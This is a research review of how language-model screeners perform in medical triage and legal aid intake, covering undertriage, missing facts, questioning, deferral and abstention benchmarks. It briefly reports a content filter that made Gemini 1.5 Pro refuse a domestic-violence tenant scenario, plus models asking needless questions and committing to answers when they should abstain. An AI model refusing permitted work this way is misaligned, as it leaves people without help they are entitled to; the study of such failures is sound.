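In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the same 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations. They compared the original prompt with a version rewritten in a patient's style. The models answered the rewritten version either in free text or with a single letter. Two language models acting as judges assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels. The table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department. Where it gives two numbers, the judges disagreed.

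| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's style, free text | Six models, patient's style, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
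| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Overall undertriage | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models undertriaged in 17% or 50% of these responses, depending on the wording and the answer format. The 50% figure also overstates the danger, because the judges rated only the main recommendation. Faced with the symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or they couldn't check. The judges had to score this as "within 24–48 hours", even though it asks for the missing information and includes a fallback that protects the patient.

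By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text responses made more urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, and 37% included at least one question for the patient.

A second study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026), gave these answers their own category. It tested three smaller models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. The judges could label a free-text answer DEFERRED if it committed to no single triage level and made the recommendation depend on information requested from the patient. This is closer to asking than to deferring, since no other person takes over the case.

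Under this stricter definition, both judges found four deferrals in 60 answers from Gemma 12B, two from Qwen and none from Gemma 4B. All four of Gemma 12B's deferrals came from symptoms-only vignettes. In one, it told a patient with signs of high blood pressure to go to the emergency department if a reading was over 180/120, gave later deadlines for lower readings, and asked for the patient's reading. A clinician judged three of the four deferrals appropriate.

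Switching from letter answers to free text raised Gemma 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% and lowered Gemma 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's fell by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Deferrals did not explain these changes. Gemma 12B's deferrals counted as correct when the judges had to choose one of the four levels, so they can't have lowered its score. Most of the differences were between neighbouring levels. Changing which letter stood for which level was enough to raise Gemma 4B's accuracy to 69.8%.

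The researchers could also tell from a model's internal activity, as it read a case, whether the case was an emergency, and this worked about equally well in both formats. The signal was weaker by the time the model picked a letter, significantly so in Gemma 12B and Qwen. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer, although it doesn't prove the cause.

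Together, the two studies undermine the 52% as an estimate of how often people with an emergency would get the wrong advice, but they don't show that the models would be safe if they could write freely. In every format, the models rarely sent the asthma patient with no measurements to the emergency department, though the clinician who checked the answers didn't consider this the only defensible advice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Neither study let the patient reply, so the scoring didn't reward sensible questions or penalize models that would have misread the answers.

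### Missing context in real cases

Real conversations have gaps that no researcher planned. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of 1,057 triage conversations from three South Korean emergency departments. The recordings excluded patients at the two most urgent of the five triage levels. The models had to distinguish the 761 patients whom nurses had rated urgent (level 3) from those at levels 4 and 5, using only what people had said.

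In 36 cases, the three best models all rated the patient as less urgent than the nurse had. Lee and colleagues attributed three of these to nurse error. Of the other 33 patients, 12 had been referred from an outpatient clinic or another hospital, which the transcripts did not mention. A referral means another clinician was already concerned, so it could easily be decisive, and a screener could find out about it by asking one question or checking the record. We can't tell how much the omission raised the risk of undertriage without knowing how many correctly rated patients had also been referred.

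Lee and colleagues then tried a prompt that instructed the models to infer severity from the conversation when facts such as vital signs were missing, and to lean away from undertriage if the severity was still unclear. The prompt also included three worked examples.

| Model | Urgent patients rated urgent | Less urgent patients rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% → 89.2% | 88.9% → 33.1% |
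| DeepSeek V3 | 64.5% → 84.2% | 58.1% → 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% → 72.4% | 42.9% → 58.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% → 85.0% | 23.3% → 42.2% |

With the new prompt's instruction to avoid undertriage, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised about 162 more urgent patients and raised about 165 more false alarms. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the change is worthwhile if missing an urgent patient is clearly worse than a false alarm. GPT-4.1, given the same instruction, missed about 68 more urgent patients. Newer models may respond differently, but a program still has to measure how a cautious instruction affects its own screener.

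*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Seven models assigned a level on the Emergency Severity Index from age, symptoms and whatever vital signs the physicians had recorded. If a measurement was missing, the researchers left it out instead of filling in a value.

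The seven models' agreement with the physicians was measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalises large disagreements more heavily. DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.467, and matched the physician's level exactly in 59.4% of cases. GPT-5 in its instant mode scored 0.176. All seven models leaned towards overtriage on average.

The models also had to choose where in the hospital to send each patient. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at this, did well when the destination depended on the affected part of the body, as with eye problems, but badly when it depended on severity. Its F1 score for the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, was 0.185 out of 1. Nedos and colleagues suggest that the records often lacked cues to severity, such as abnormal vital signs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare complete with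 incomplete records, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Physicians had mostly skipped vital signs for patients who were clearly not very ill, so a blank in these records was a mild sign of good health. In the Brazilian data on nurse triage, however, a missing oxygen reading was associated with undertriage. A model that receives only the blank cannot distinguish these cases, so a hospital should find out why its staff leave fields empty before it connects a screener to its records.

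### Models that stop at the first complaint

Asking for missing facts helps only if the model uses the answers. In September 2026, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The models read 425 simulated nurse-patient conversations and 50 written by clinicians. Each model rated the urgency after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points.

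The models' agreement (weighted kappa) was between 0.59 and 0.70 when they were given the complete records behind the simulated conversations. It was lower at every point in the conversations themselves, and did not improve significantly between the first four turns and the end. Deleting the first four turns changed the agreement for the rest of the conversation, while deleting later turns made almost no difference.

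When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they listed more of them in the most urgent cases. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct triage level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its initial value as the conversation went on. All six models undertriaged the most urgent patients at every point. Turning on extended reasoning did not fix the problem.

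In another experiment, the models could wait for more of the conversation before committing to a level. Most committed after seeing a quarter or half of what followed the opening. Three clinicians who read 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. When they committed, the clinicians' kappa was between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model's was 0.295.

The clinicians' figures are surprisingly high, given that Californian nurses misjudged about a third of real visits. The conversations were generated from records with a known urgency level, so they may be clearer than real ones. That makes the models' failure more serious, because the conversations contained the evidence they needed. Even a well-chosen further question has little value for a screener that behaves like this, since the answer won't improve the decision. The failure is also consistent with the ELICITED result that collecting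 more facts did not always make the urgency clearer.

Before relying on a screener that asks questions, a program can test it by changing one decisive answer near the end of a finished conversation and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

### How two designs treat an unanswered question

Making a model answer a fixed list of questions can stop it from settling on its first assessment. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) does this for telephone triage. Telephone triage nurses follow written guidelines, each with a list of questions ordered from signs of an immediate emergency to problems a caller can treat at home. ALLMTS reads a nurse's note of the call, picks one of 314 guidelines and has a language model answer every question on its list with "true" or "false". Ordinary software then finds the most urgent question answered "true" and recommends the level of care attached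 to it.

ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as false. If a note reports chest pain but doesn't say whether the caller is struggling to breathe, the system records that the caller is not. The system's list of questions starts with the most urgent, so each gap can only move the caller down the list. If every answer is false, the system abstains from making a recommendation and has no fallback. This happened in 9 of the 566 cases in the main test.

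On those 566 cases, ALLMTS chose the right level 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the same language model without the guidelines. But each case was written to test one guideline question and contained enough detail to answer it. On two older sets of vignettes with less detail, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. More than half of the errors in the first set were cases with no recommendation, while most errors in the second were definite but wrong answers. Clinical experts said that the vignettes had too little detail for the guidelines and that a nurse would have needed to ask a clarifying question.

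Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with a third answer, "unknown", that leads to a question or to review by a nurse. This makes it easy to test whether a case is determinable. The first "true" settles the case only if the answer to every more urgent question is known to be "false". If any of those answers is unknown, the caller may need faster care, so the tool should ask that question. Unknown answers to less urgent questions don't matter.

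The second design is used by patients directly. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) presents SAFE-Triage, a framework for evaluating patient-facing triage tools. It combines human ratings, automatic measures, a language model as judge and simulated cases, and it rates, among other qualities, whether a tool asks enough questions. The researchers tried it on two tools. One was the language model GPT-5.2 with written instructions, and the other used a statistical model to set the urgency and asked the patient yes-or-no questions.

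In simulated conversations with two triage tools, the yes-or-no tool received "no" whenever the patient's record did not mention a symptom. Of all the answers it received, 78% were "no", and nobody could determine how many of those were real denials. The simulated patient could, however, tell the other tool that something was not known.

Clinicians rated both tools on a scale from 1 to 6 and gave each its lowest rating for asking enough questions, with 4.08 for the yes-or-no tool and 5.18 for the language model. A separate test used the records of 10,030 emergency visits instead of conversations, and the yes-or-no tool again counted undocumented symptoms as absent. It undertriaged 29.8% of patients, compared with 13.1% for the language model, while their overtriage rates were within about two percentage points of each other. Among patients nurses had put at level 1, the yes-or-no tool rated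 45.1% at level 3 or less urgent, compared with 1.9% for the language model.

That pattern would be expected if blanks were treated as denials, but the comparison can't isolate the cause because the tools also differed in how they set urgency and in their language models. The nurses who set the reference levels had also seen the patients and their vital signs, information that neither tool had.

Repeating a test would not reveal that a tool always reads a blank as "no", because the tool would make the same error each time. Over 20 runs of the same vignette, the yes-or-no tool gave the same urgency level every time, whereas the language model gave its most common level in 85% of runs on average. To find the error, a tester has to remove a decisive fact from a complete case and check whether the tool asks for it, passes the case to a person or carries on as if the answer were "no".

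The simulated patient used to test the language model expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies, which made the test easy in one respect. Real patients will more often say they don't know whether their chest pain is "crushing" or when a fever began, and a tool with only "yes" and "no" buttons makes them guess.

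## What legal aid screening studies found

Each legal aid program writes its own intake rules and may revise them from week to week as grants start and end, whereas medical triage standards change slowly. Ordinary software can check the fixed rules, such as the service area and the income ceiling. Other rules are open-textured, meaning their wording leaves room for judgement. One Missouri program takes cases in which the "tenant has good claims against the landlord", and an intake worker has to decide which claims are good. According to Stanford Legal Design Lab, a program may have more than 30 intake rules, in guides of up to seven pages.

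Eligible applicants may still get no help. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) estimates in its 2027 budget request that the programs it funds turn away 1.8 million eligible people a year, 49% of those who apply. The Indiana Citizen, citing the same request, reports that 3.7 million people seek help, of whom 1.1 million get all they need and 800,000 get some.

LSC attributes the 49% to a lack of resources, but an earlier count shows more than one cause. For four weeks in October 2021, programs recorded what happened to about 147,000 eligible legal problems. LSC's *Reports from the Field* estimates from this that 938,000 problems a year got no help, for these reasons:

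- 52% fell outside the priorities that the program had set.
- 18% were within the priorities, but the program had no money to take them.
- 30% fell through mainly because the program and the applicant lost touch.

Programs had hoped to help with the last group, about 280,000 problems a year. A screener that answers at night and follows up when applicants don't reply might keep some of those applicants. It can do little about the other 70%, because faster screening doesn't add lawyers. The count also omits everyone who gave up before finishing intake.

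### The Missouri tenant tool

Housing made up 35.7% of the cases that programs closed in 2025, more than any other subject, according to LSC. Steenhuis and Westermann built their 2024 screening tool for tenants, together with four programs in Missouri. Coded rules check the tenant's location and the federal requirements. The tenant then describes the problem, and a language model, GPT-4-turbo, reads the description alongside the local program's full intake rules. It either tells the tenant whether they qualify or asks a follow-up question, with a limit of ten questions. The interview takes about five minutes.

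For the main test, the researchers generated 16 scenarios with ChatGPT, edited them and decided the correct first reply to each under the rules of three programs. Across the 48 pairs of scenario and program, the correct reply was to accept in 18, deny in 25 and ask a question in five. The program in western Missouri would have accepted two of the 16 tenants, while each of the other two would have accepted eight.

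Eight models each answered all 48 pairs, giving 384 outputs. Steenhuis and Westermann counted 83 needless questions, 49 wrong acceptances and three wrong denials. The table shows the counts for each model, worked out from the published scores. The last column applies the losses from the tenant example: 20 for a wrong denial, 1 for a wrong acceptance and 0.1 for a question.

| Model | Ineligible pairs denied, of 25 | Needless questions | Wrong acceptances | Wrong denials | Total loss |
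|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 19 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 23.5 |

The six models that never wrongly denied anyone recognised fewer than half of the ineligible pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sent 18 of 25 ineligible tenants on to another question or to the program's phone queue. Some of those questions would have led to a correct denial later, but the test scored only the first reply. The number of ineligible cases that would take up staff time because of this caution is therefore between the number the model wrongly accepted and the total it failed to deny.

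With these losses, caution is still worthwhile. Sending all 48 tenants forward would give a total loss of 30, while the six cautious models had losses between 5 and 9. GPT-4-turbo had the best F1 score, the usual measure of accuracy, at 0.82 against 0.69 for the next model, yet its loss was only a little lower than that of sending everyone forward. Nearly all of that loss came from one qualified tenant in eastern Missouri whom it turned away. One case may be bad luck, but a program that chose its model by F1 score would not have noticed the error.

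GPT-4-turbo also had an advantage because the researchers had refined their instructions using it. A program that switches to a newer model should therefore repeat its tests, even if the newer model is better in general. All eight models are now more than two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a current model.

The way a program writes its rules may matter as much as the model. GPT-4-turbo gave the expected reply in 15 of 16 cases under the eastern program's rules, which are the longest and include examples. It did so in 11 of 16 under the mid-Missouri program's rules, which are much shorter and list 12 grounds for accepting a case. Three programs are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the rules.

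Judging by the scores, Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave no usable answer for two of its 48 pairs. Both probably involved the scenario that Steenhuis and Westermann say it censored, in which a landlord refuses to renew the lease of a domestic violence survivor after a call to the police. Such a content filter makes the screener abstain, with no fallback, for some of the people who most need a lawyer.

### Too many questions and too few

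Only five of the 48 pairs called for a question, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model asks when it should. Together, the eight models asked a question in 25 of the 40 instances where one was needed. But they asked 108 questions in all, so fewer than one in four was needed.

Some of the questions counted as needless were justified. In one scenario, a landlord threatens to throw out a tenant who has a support animal. The researchers had marked the case as a denial in western Missouri, but GPT-4-turbo asked which city the tenant lived in and whether the landlord had gone to court. The researchers' label was wrong because the program does accept tenants at risk of eviction in Kansas City, so the answer depended on the city. They found two such mistakes among GPT-4-turbo's nine apparent errors and attributed a third to the ambiguous rule about tenants whom a court has already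 evicted.

In a second test, the researchers played tenants who revealed information gradually. A managing attorney at one of the programs read the 11 transcripts, judged the overall result correct in 73% of them and gave the tool the highest satisfaction score. But in 63%, the attorney thought the tool had missed questions that would have improved the intake.

The two tests seem to contradict each other because they measure questions against different decisions. Steenhuis and Westermann suspect that the attorney wanted the facts a lawyer needs to decide whether to represent someone, while the tool only had to find out whether the tenant met the minimum standard. The date a boiler broke, for example, can be decisive for the lawyer even when it is irrelevant to the screen. Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that some programs also asked for more follow-up questions after the tool went live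 in 2025 as an optional self-check. The answers would save staff a phone call, but the extra questions would lead more applicants to drop out before the end.

Steenhuis and Harvey later tested whether a tool can find a fact that the applicant leaves out. Their system, FETCH, refers people to the right kind of lawyer for the Oregon State Bar and does not decide eligibility. Each of 200 synthetic cases had an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category. FETCH asked a question that brought out the hidden fact in 138 cases, or 69%.

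The rate varied widely by subject and was two out of 20 in cases about domestic violence. One applicant asks for advice on separating from a partner and doesn't mention that the partner has cut off access to their bank account. Nothing in the message hints at abuse, so a model that picks questions from the message alone is unlikely to ask about it. For this reason, specialists recommend screening for domestic violence in all family law intake, and a legal aid program can write such questions into the software instead of leaving them to the model.

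A well-chosen question did not always help. When the hidden fact was where or how an injury happened, FETCH asked about it in 19 of 20 cases but reached the expected category in only five. Across all subjects, it reached the expected category in 90 of the 138 cases where it obtained the fact. The medical models that stuck to their initial assessment of a patient had the same weakness.

### A prototype that leaves refusals to staff

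In 2025, Stanford students worked with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino to build a prototype that does not refuse anyone automatically. It interviews the tenant by chat, flags possible eligibility problems and writes a summary for the staff, who review every case. The society's attorneys had insisted that only a person should decide that someone is ineligible.

A law student or attorney set the expected outcome for 16 test scenarios. Stanford Legal Design Lab reports that the prototype's eligibility decisions matched those outcomes about 90% of the time and that it turned away no eligible clients. In one scenario, the client's income was slightly above the limit, but a disability might have qualified them for an exception. The prototype noted the income and passed the case to staff.

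The tool made no wrong denials mostly because it was designed so that it could not refuse anyone. At most, it told an ineligible client that they "might not" qualify and that a person would confirm. These cases then go into the staff's queue, so any saving has to come from shorter interviews and ready-made notes. A simulated chat took five to ten minutes, compared with about 15 for a typical phone intake, but real clients may type more slowly.

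The interviews had smaller faults. After one client wrote, "I have an eviction hearing on April 1," an early version asked whether there was a court date. In another scenario, the summary covered the eviction but left out a possible claim about mold, which attorneys thought a human intake worker would have flagged. When a client mentioned both an eviction and a dispute with a partner who shared the home, the prototype pursued both and lost focus.

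### What small simulated tests can miss

A model that makes no wrong denials in 18 qualifying cases may still have a high rate of wrong denials. If its true rate were 15%, it would have about a 5% chance of making none in 18 independent cases. For San Bernardino, the corresponding rate is about 17% if all 16 clients were eligible, and higher if some were not. To show that a screener wrongly denies fewer than 1% of qualified applicants, a program would need about 300 qualified cases with no wrong denials. Running eight models on the same 16 stories doesn't increase the number of independent cases.

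In synthetic cases, the scenario writers decide what the tenant knows and says, so the cases leave out tenants who misread a question, lose the connection or describe a housemate's threats as a voodoo doll.

*AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report* (Hagan and Al Haider, 2026) describes a follow-up project in which another group of Stanford students built a phone screener for a legal aid housing line. When the legal aid program's paralegals tried the screener, it rejected a caller too early, sent a case to the wrong place and broke down in Spanish. Earlier tests with simulated callers and fellow students had not exposed any of these problems.

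An early version of the phone screener could tell callers at the end of the call that they did not qualify. The students replaced this with a tentative flag for a person to review. They wanted to protect distressed callers from an automated refusal, and they expected callers who sensed a rejection coming to start giving false answers. Both reasons apply to written screeners too. None of the tools from that class was ready for wide release by summer 2026.

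Larger tests will also need better answer keys. In another project from the same class, two experienced reviewers checked synthetic eviction notices for legal defects and disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the model. If a program scores a screener against one reviewer's opinion, some of the apparent errors will be points on which reviewers themselves disagree. The program should have two people label each test case and settle their disagreements before it scores the software.

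### How "you may not qualify" can deter people

The Missouri tool's predictions come with a phone number and a warning that the AI can be wrong, but a tenant who expects a refusal has little reason to wait on hold for hours. Steenhuis and Westermann measured whether the predictions matched the rules but did not measure how many tenants called afterwards.

A soft denial saves staff time only if it stops people from calling, because otherwise the program does the same interviews as before. But some of the people who don't call will be qualified.

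If the message deters 40% of people, whether or not they qualify, the expected loss for the tenant with a 30% chance of qualifying is 0.3 × 0.4 × 20 for missed help plus 0.7 × 0.6 × 1 for wasted interviews, or 2.82. Accepting this tenant would reduce the expected loss to 0.70. For the tenant with a 1% chance, the expected loss is 0.67 with the message and 0.99 with acceptance, so the message is the better choice.

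If the message deters qualified and unqualified people equally, giving it is better than accepting the applicant only when the applicant's chance of qualifying is below about 4.8%. The same threshold applies to an outright rejection when a program has no reviewers. The phone number makes each wrong denial less harmful, but it doesn't justify giving the message to people the program shouldn't reject.

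The threshold can be higher if the message discourages unqualified people more often than qualified people. A 30% threshold would require unqualified people to be almost nine times as likely to stay away. That is unlikely if the message gives no reason, because tenants who have never seen the intake rules can't tell whether the prediction is wrong. A more specific message could help: "This program only covers homes inside the city. If yours is inside, please call." A tenant whose address the system misread would then know to ignore the prediction.

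The evidence on deterrence is indirect. Hagan and Al Haider report that users under stress tended to trust polished output too readily in tests of a tool for reopening eviction cases. The testers were students and others playing tenants in a calm room, and the team warned that frightened tenants might check even less. In LSC's count, many applicants drop out without any discouragement. A program could measure deterrence directly by showing a neutral message to a random half of the people who would otherwise read "you may not qualify", then comparing how many in each half complete intake and turn out to be eligible.

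### What a wrong denial costs a tenant

The harm of a wrong denial depends on how much a lawyer would have helped. Randomised trials can measure this because a lottery decides who is offered a lawyer, so the two groups are otherwise alike.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a randomized trial with 129 tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts District Court. About two-thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those given only limited help. Tenants offered full representation also gained payments or rent waivers worth an average of 9.4 months' rent, compared with 1.9 months for the other group. Tenants with no help at all might have done even worse.

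The same researchers, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, ran a second trial, this time in a Massachusetts Housing Court. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (2012) compared an offer of full representation with a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who helps tenants at the courthouse. It found no statistically significant evidence that the offer of full representation had any effect on the outcomes that mattered. The researchers warned against reading too much or too little into this result.

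The trial had 184 cases. If the groups were of equal size and about half of the tenants kept their homes, chance alone could produce a gap of 14 percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in the District Court.

Several differences could explain the contrast. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary by a research network that runs randomised trials, suggests that the lawyer-for-the-day program may have been unusually good. Housing specialists also led forceful mediation sessions in the Housing Court, which may have left lawyers less room to change the result. In slides on the two trials, Greiner and colleagues describe the District Court lawyers as confrontational and the Housing Court lawyers as deal-brokers.

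According to the slides, the District Court provider also sought out tenants and screened them individually, while in the Housing Court trial tenants came forward themselves and nobody screened them. Perhaps a lawyer makes a large difference only in some cases, and the District Court provider was good at finding those cases. The two trials differ in too many ways to settle this, but if it is true, a screener that checks only eligibility misses much of the value of selection.

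Evidence from New York favours representation. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) found that in an earlier trial there, 22% of represented tenants had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of unrepresented tenants. *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022) reports that a much larger city program also improved outcomes.

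These results give a rough check on the 20-to-1 ratio in the tenant example. About 51% of eligible applicants get some help, and LSC says 29% of the people its programs help get full representation. A qualified tenant who passes the screen therefore has roughly a 15% chance of getting a lawyer for the whole case. If the lawyer is worth 7.5 months' rent, as in the District Court, a wrong denial costs that tenant an average of 1.1 months' rent. If rent is $1,000 a month and a wasted interview costs the program $40, the wrong denial costs about 28 times as much as the wasted interview.

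The true ratio could be well above or below that. Eviction cases may get a lawyer more often than other cases, brief advice has some value too, and losing a home does more harm than the rent alone reflects. On the other hand, a program at capacity may give the lawyer to another tenant who needs one as much. If the Housing Court result applies, full representation adds little to a good lawyer-for-the-day program, so a tenant the screener wrongly rejects loses much less if they can still use that program. A screener that tells a tenant they may not qualify should therefore also say where and when to find such a lawyer.

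## Whether models choose well between these actions, and how they are trained to

Most tests of language models measure one action at a time, such as whether a model abstains or asks for the right fact. But a screener has to choose among deciding, asking and deferring on the same case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, October 2026) tests that choice directly, though in medical diagnosis instead of screening.

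### Three models in 200 identical situations

Yang and Wu tested models on 50 synthetic patients with 49 different conditions. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the facts in each patient's record, which gave 200 situations. A model could name a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. They didn't tell the model how much of the record was hidden. If it asked, it chose one question from a list of questions the record could still answer. It then received the true answer and had to name a diagnosis or pass the case to a clinician.

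| Model | Decided | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 25 of 50 cases |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 3 of 50 cases |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 1 of 50 cases |

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. They still disagreed in 37 of the 50 cases where they could see all the information, so missing information doesn't explain the disagreement. GPT-5.6 passed 51 cases to a clinician and Gemini passed three, so a hospital that replaced one with the other would change its clinicians' workload even if its instructions stayed the same. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT-5.6 ran with reasoning turned off and the other two models ran on their providers' defaults.

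Qwen had some reason to ask questions about complete records, since it wasn't told they were complete and a complete record doesn't always settle the diagnosis. But real applicants also run out of information to give, and a screener that keeps asking them needs a fallback. When Qwen asked about a complete record, the experiment just counted the case as unresolved.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In the 105 situations where it asked and a fact was available, they compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen decided 71 cases after receiving the chosen fact and got 46 right, compared with 60 decided and 40 right after the random fact. Its own questions therefore led to 11 more decisions, with six more right and five more wrong. In the 81 situations where the two facts differed, the chosen fact led to a better outcome 16 times and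 a worse one 16 times. The comparison is rough because it used only one random draw per situation, but it suggests that Qwen's own questions made it more likely to decide without making its decisions more reliable.

### What the extra options changed

The researchers then ran Qwen on the same 200 situations with only two options, to decide or to abstain.

| Outcome for Qwen | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
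|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong decision | 32 | 30 |
| No decision | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen changed 14 of its 32 wrong decisions to a deferral or a right decision, and 15 of its 63 abstentions to right decisions. But it no longer made 43 of its 105 right decisions. It still made 30 wrong decisions, almost as many as before. At most 18 of these were original errors, so at least 12 came in situations where Qwen had previously been right or had abstained.

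Overall, Qwen made two fewer errors and left 29 more cases undecided. That trade-off is worthwhile only if an error is at least 14.5 times as bad as an undecided case, and the difference of two errors could easily be due to chance. In the tenant example, a wrong denial is 40 times as bad as abstaining, while a wrong acceptance is only twice as bad. The same policy could therefore be worthwhile if it removes wrong denials but not if it removes wrong acceptances.

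The data give the right diagnosis for every patient but not the right action. A deferral counts as a rescue whenever Qwen would have been wrong, even if asking one question would have solved the case. Deferring can also count as losing a right decision when Qwen's answer would have been a lucky guess. A program with a written screening rule can do better by labelling each of its own test cases with the right action, much as PSEBench does for hospital incident reports.

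### Exam questions with a way out

Several medical benchmarks from 2026 test the simpler choice between answering and abstaining, usually by altering exam questions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi et al., 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, which removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and adds "I abstain". The instructions described abstaining as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and left only the options.

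The wording of the option also affects how often models choose it. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, on three sets of medical questions. They replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong answers also listed, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" just over 50% of the time when that was the option offered, compared with 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". Most of the other models also chose "None of the above" most often and "I need assistance" least often.

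"I need assistance" is the action closest to deferring, so this finding is a problem for anyone who plans to let a screener decide when to call a person. The wording of the action may change how many cases reach the reviewers. A program could compare "I need assistance" with something like "The file does not settle this" before it decides how many reviewers it needs.

When Guo and colleagues offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, the models chose "I don't know" in 5–9% of cases on average, depending on the dataset, and a wrong option in 52–71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Larger models were better at finding the right answer when it was among the options, but within the Gemma and Llama families the gap between that skill and abstaining, which the researchers call the humility deficit, grew with size.

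These results don't transfer directly to incomplete cases. Both benchmarks give all the patient's details but no correct option except "None of the above", and choosing it takes medical knowledge as well as caution. A screener usually has fixed options (accept or reject) but is missing some of the applicant's details.

MedAbstain comes closer to this situation. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-4.1 on about 2,000 exam questions in four versions, with or without an option to abstain and with or without a key detail that GPT-4.1-mini had deleted. It measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets. Adding the option to abstain made the models much more uncertain, while deleting the key detail had a smaller effect. A longer list of options leaves room for larger sets, which may explain part of this, but ideally the missing detail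 would still have had the larger effect.

Human annotators checked 49 of the shortened questions given to Qwen models and thought a doctor should abstain on 38 of them. The models abstained on 5 of those 38 and on 2 of the other 11. Their abstentions were therefore usually right, but they answered 33 questions that the annotators thought a doctor should leave open. The 11 questions that didn't call for abstention show that deleting an important detail doesn't always make a case undeterminable. The instructions also encouraged the models to answer, by stating that one option was correct and telling them to make their best effort.

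Showing the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step made little difference. Turning on the Qwen models' thinking mode made them abstain slightly less.

### Answering patients too soon

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, measured it in five models between November 2025 and April 2026. They tested the models on exam questions with no correct option, 861 health conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, and 191 requests that physicians had written to push models into unsafe advice. The table shows how often each model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to abstain or express uncertainty when unsure.

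| Model | Exam questions with no right option (MedQA) | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the adversarial requests. A buyer therefore can't judge a model's general caution from its score on one kind of test.

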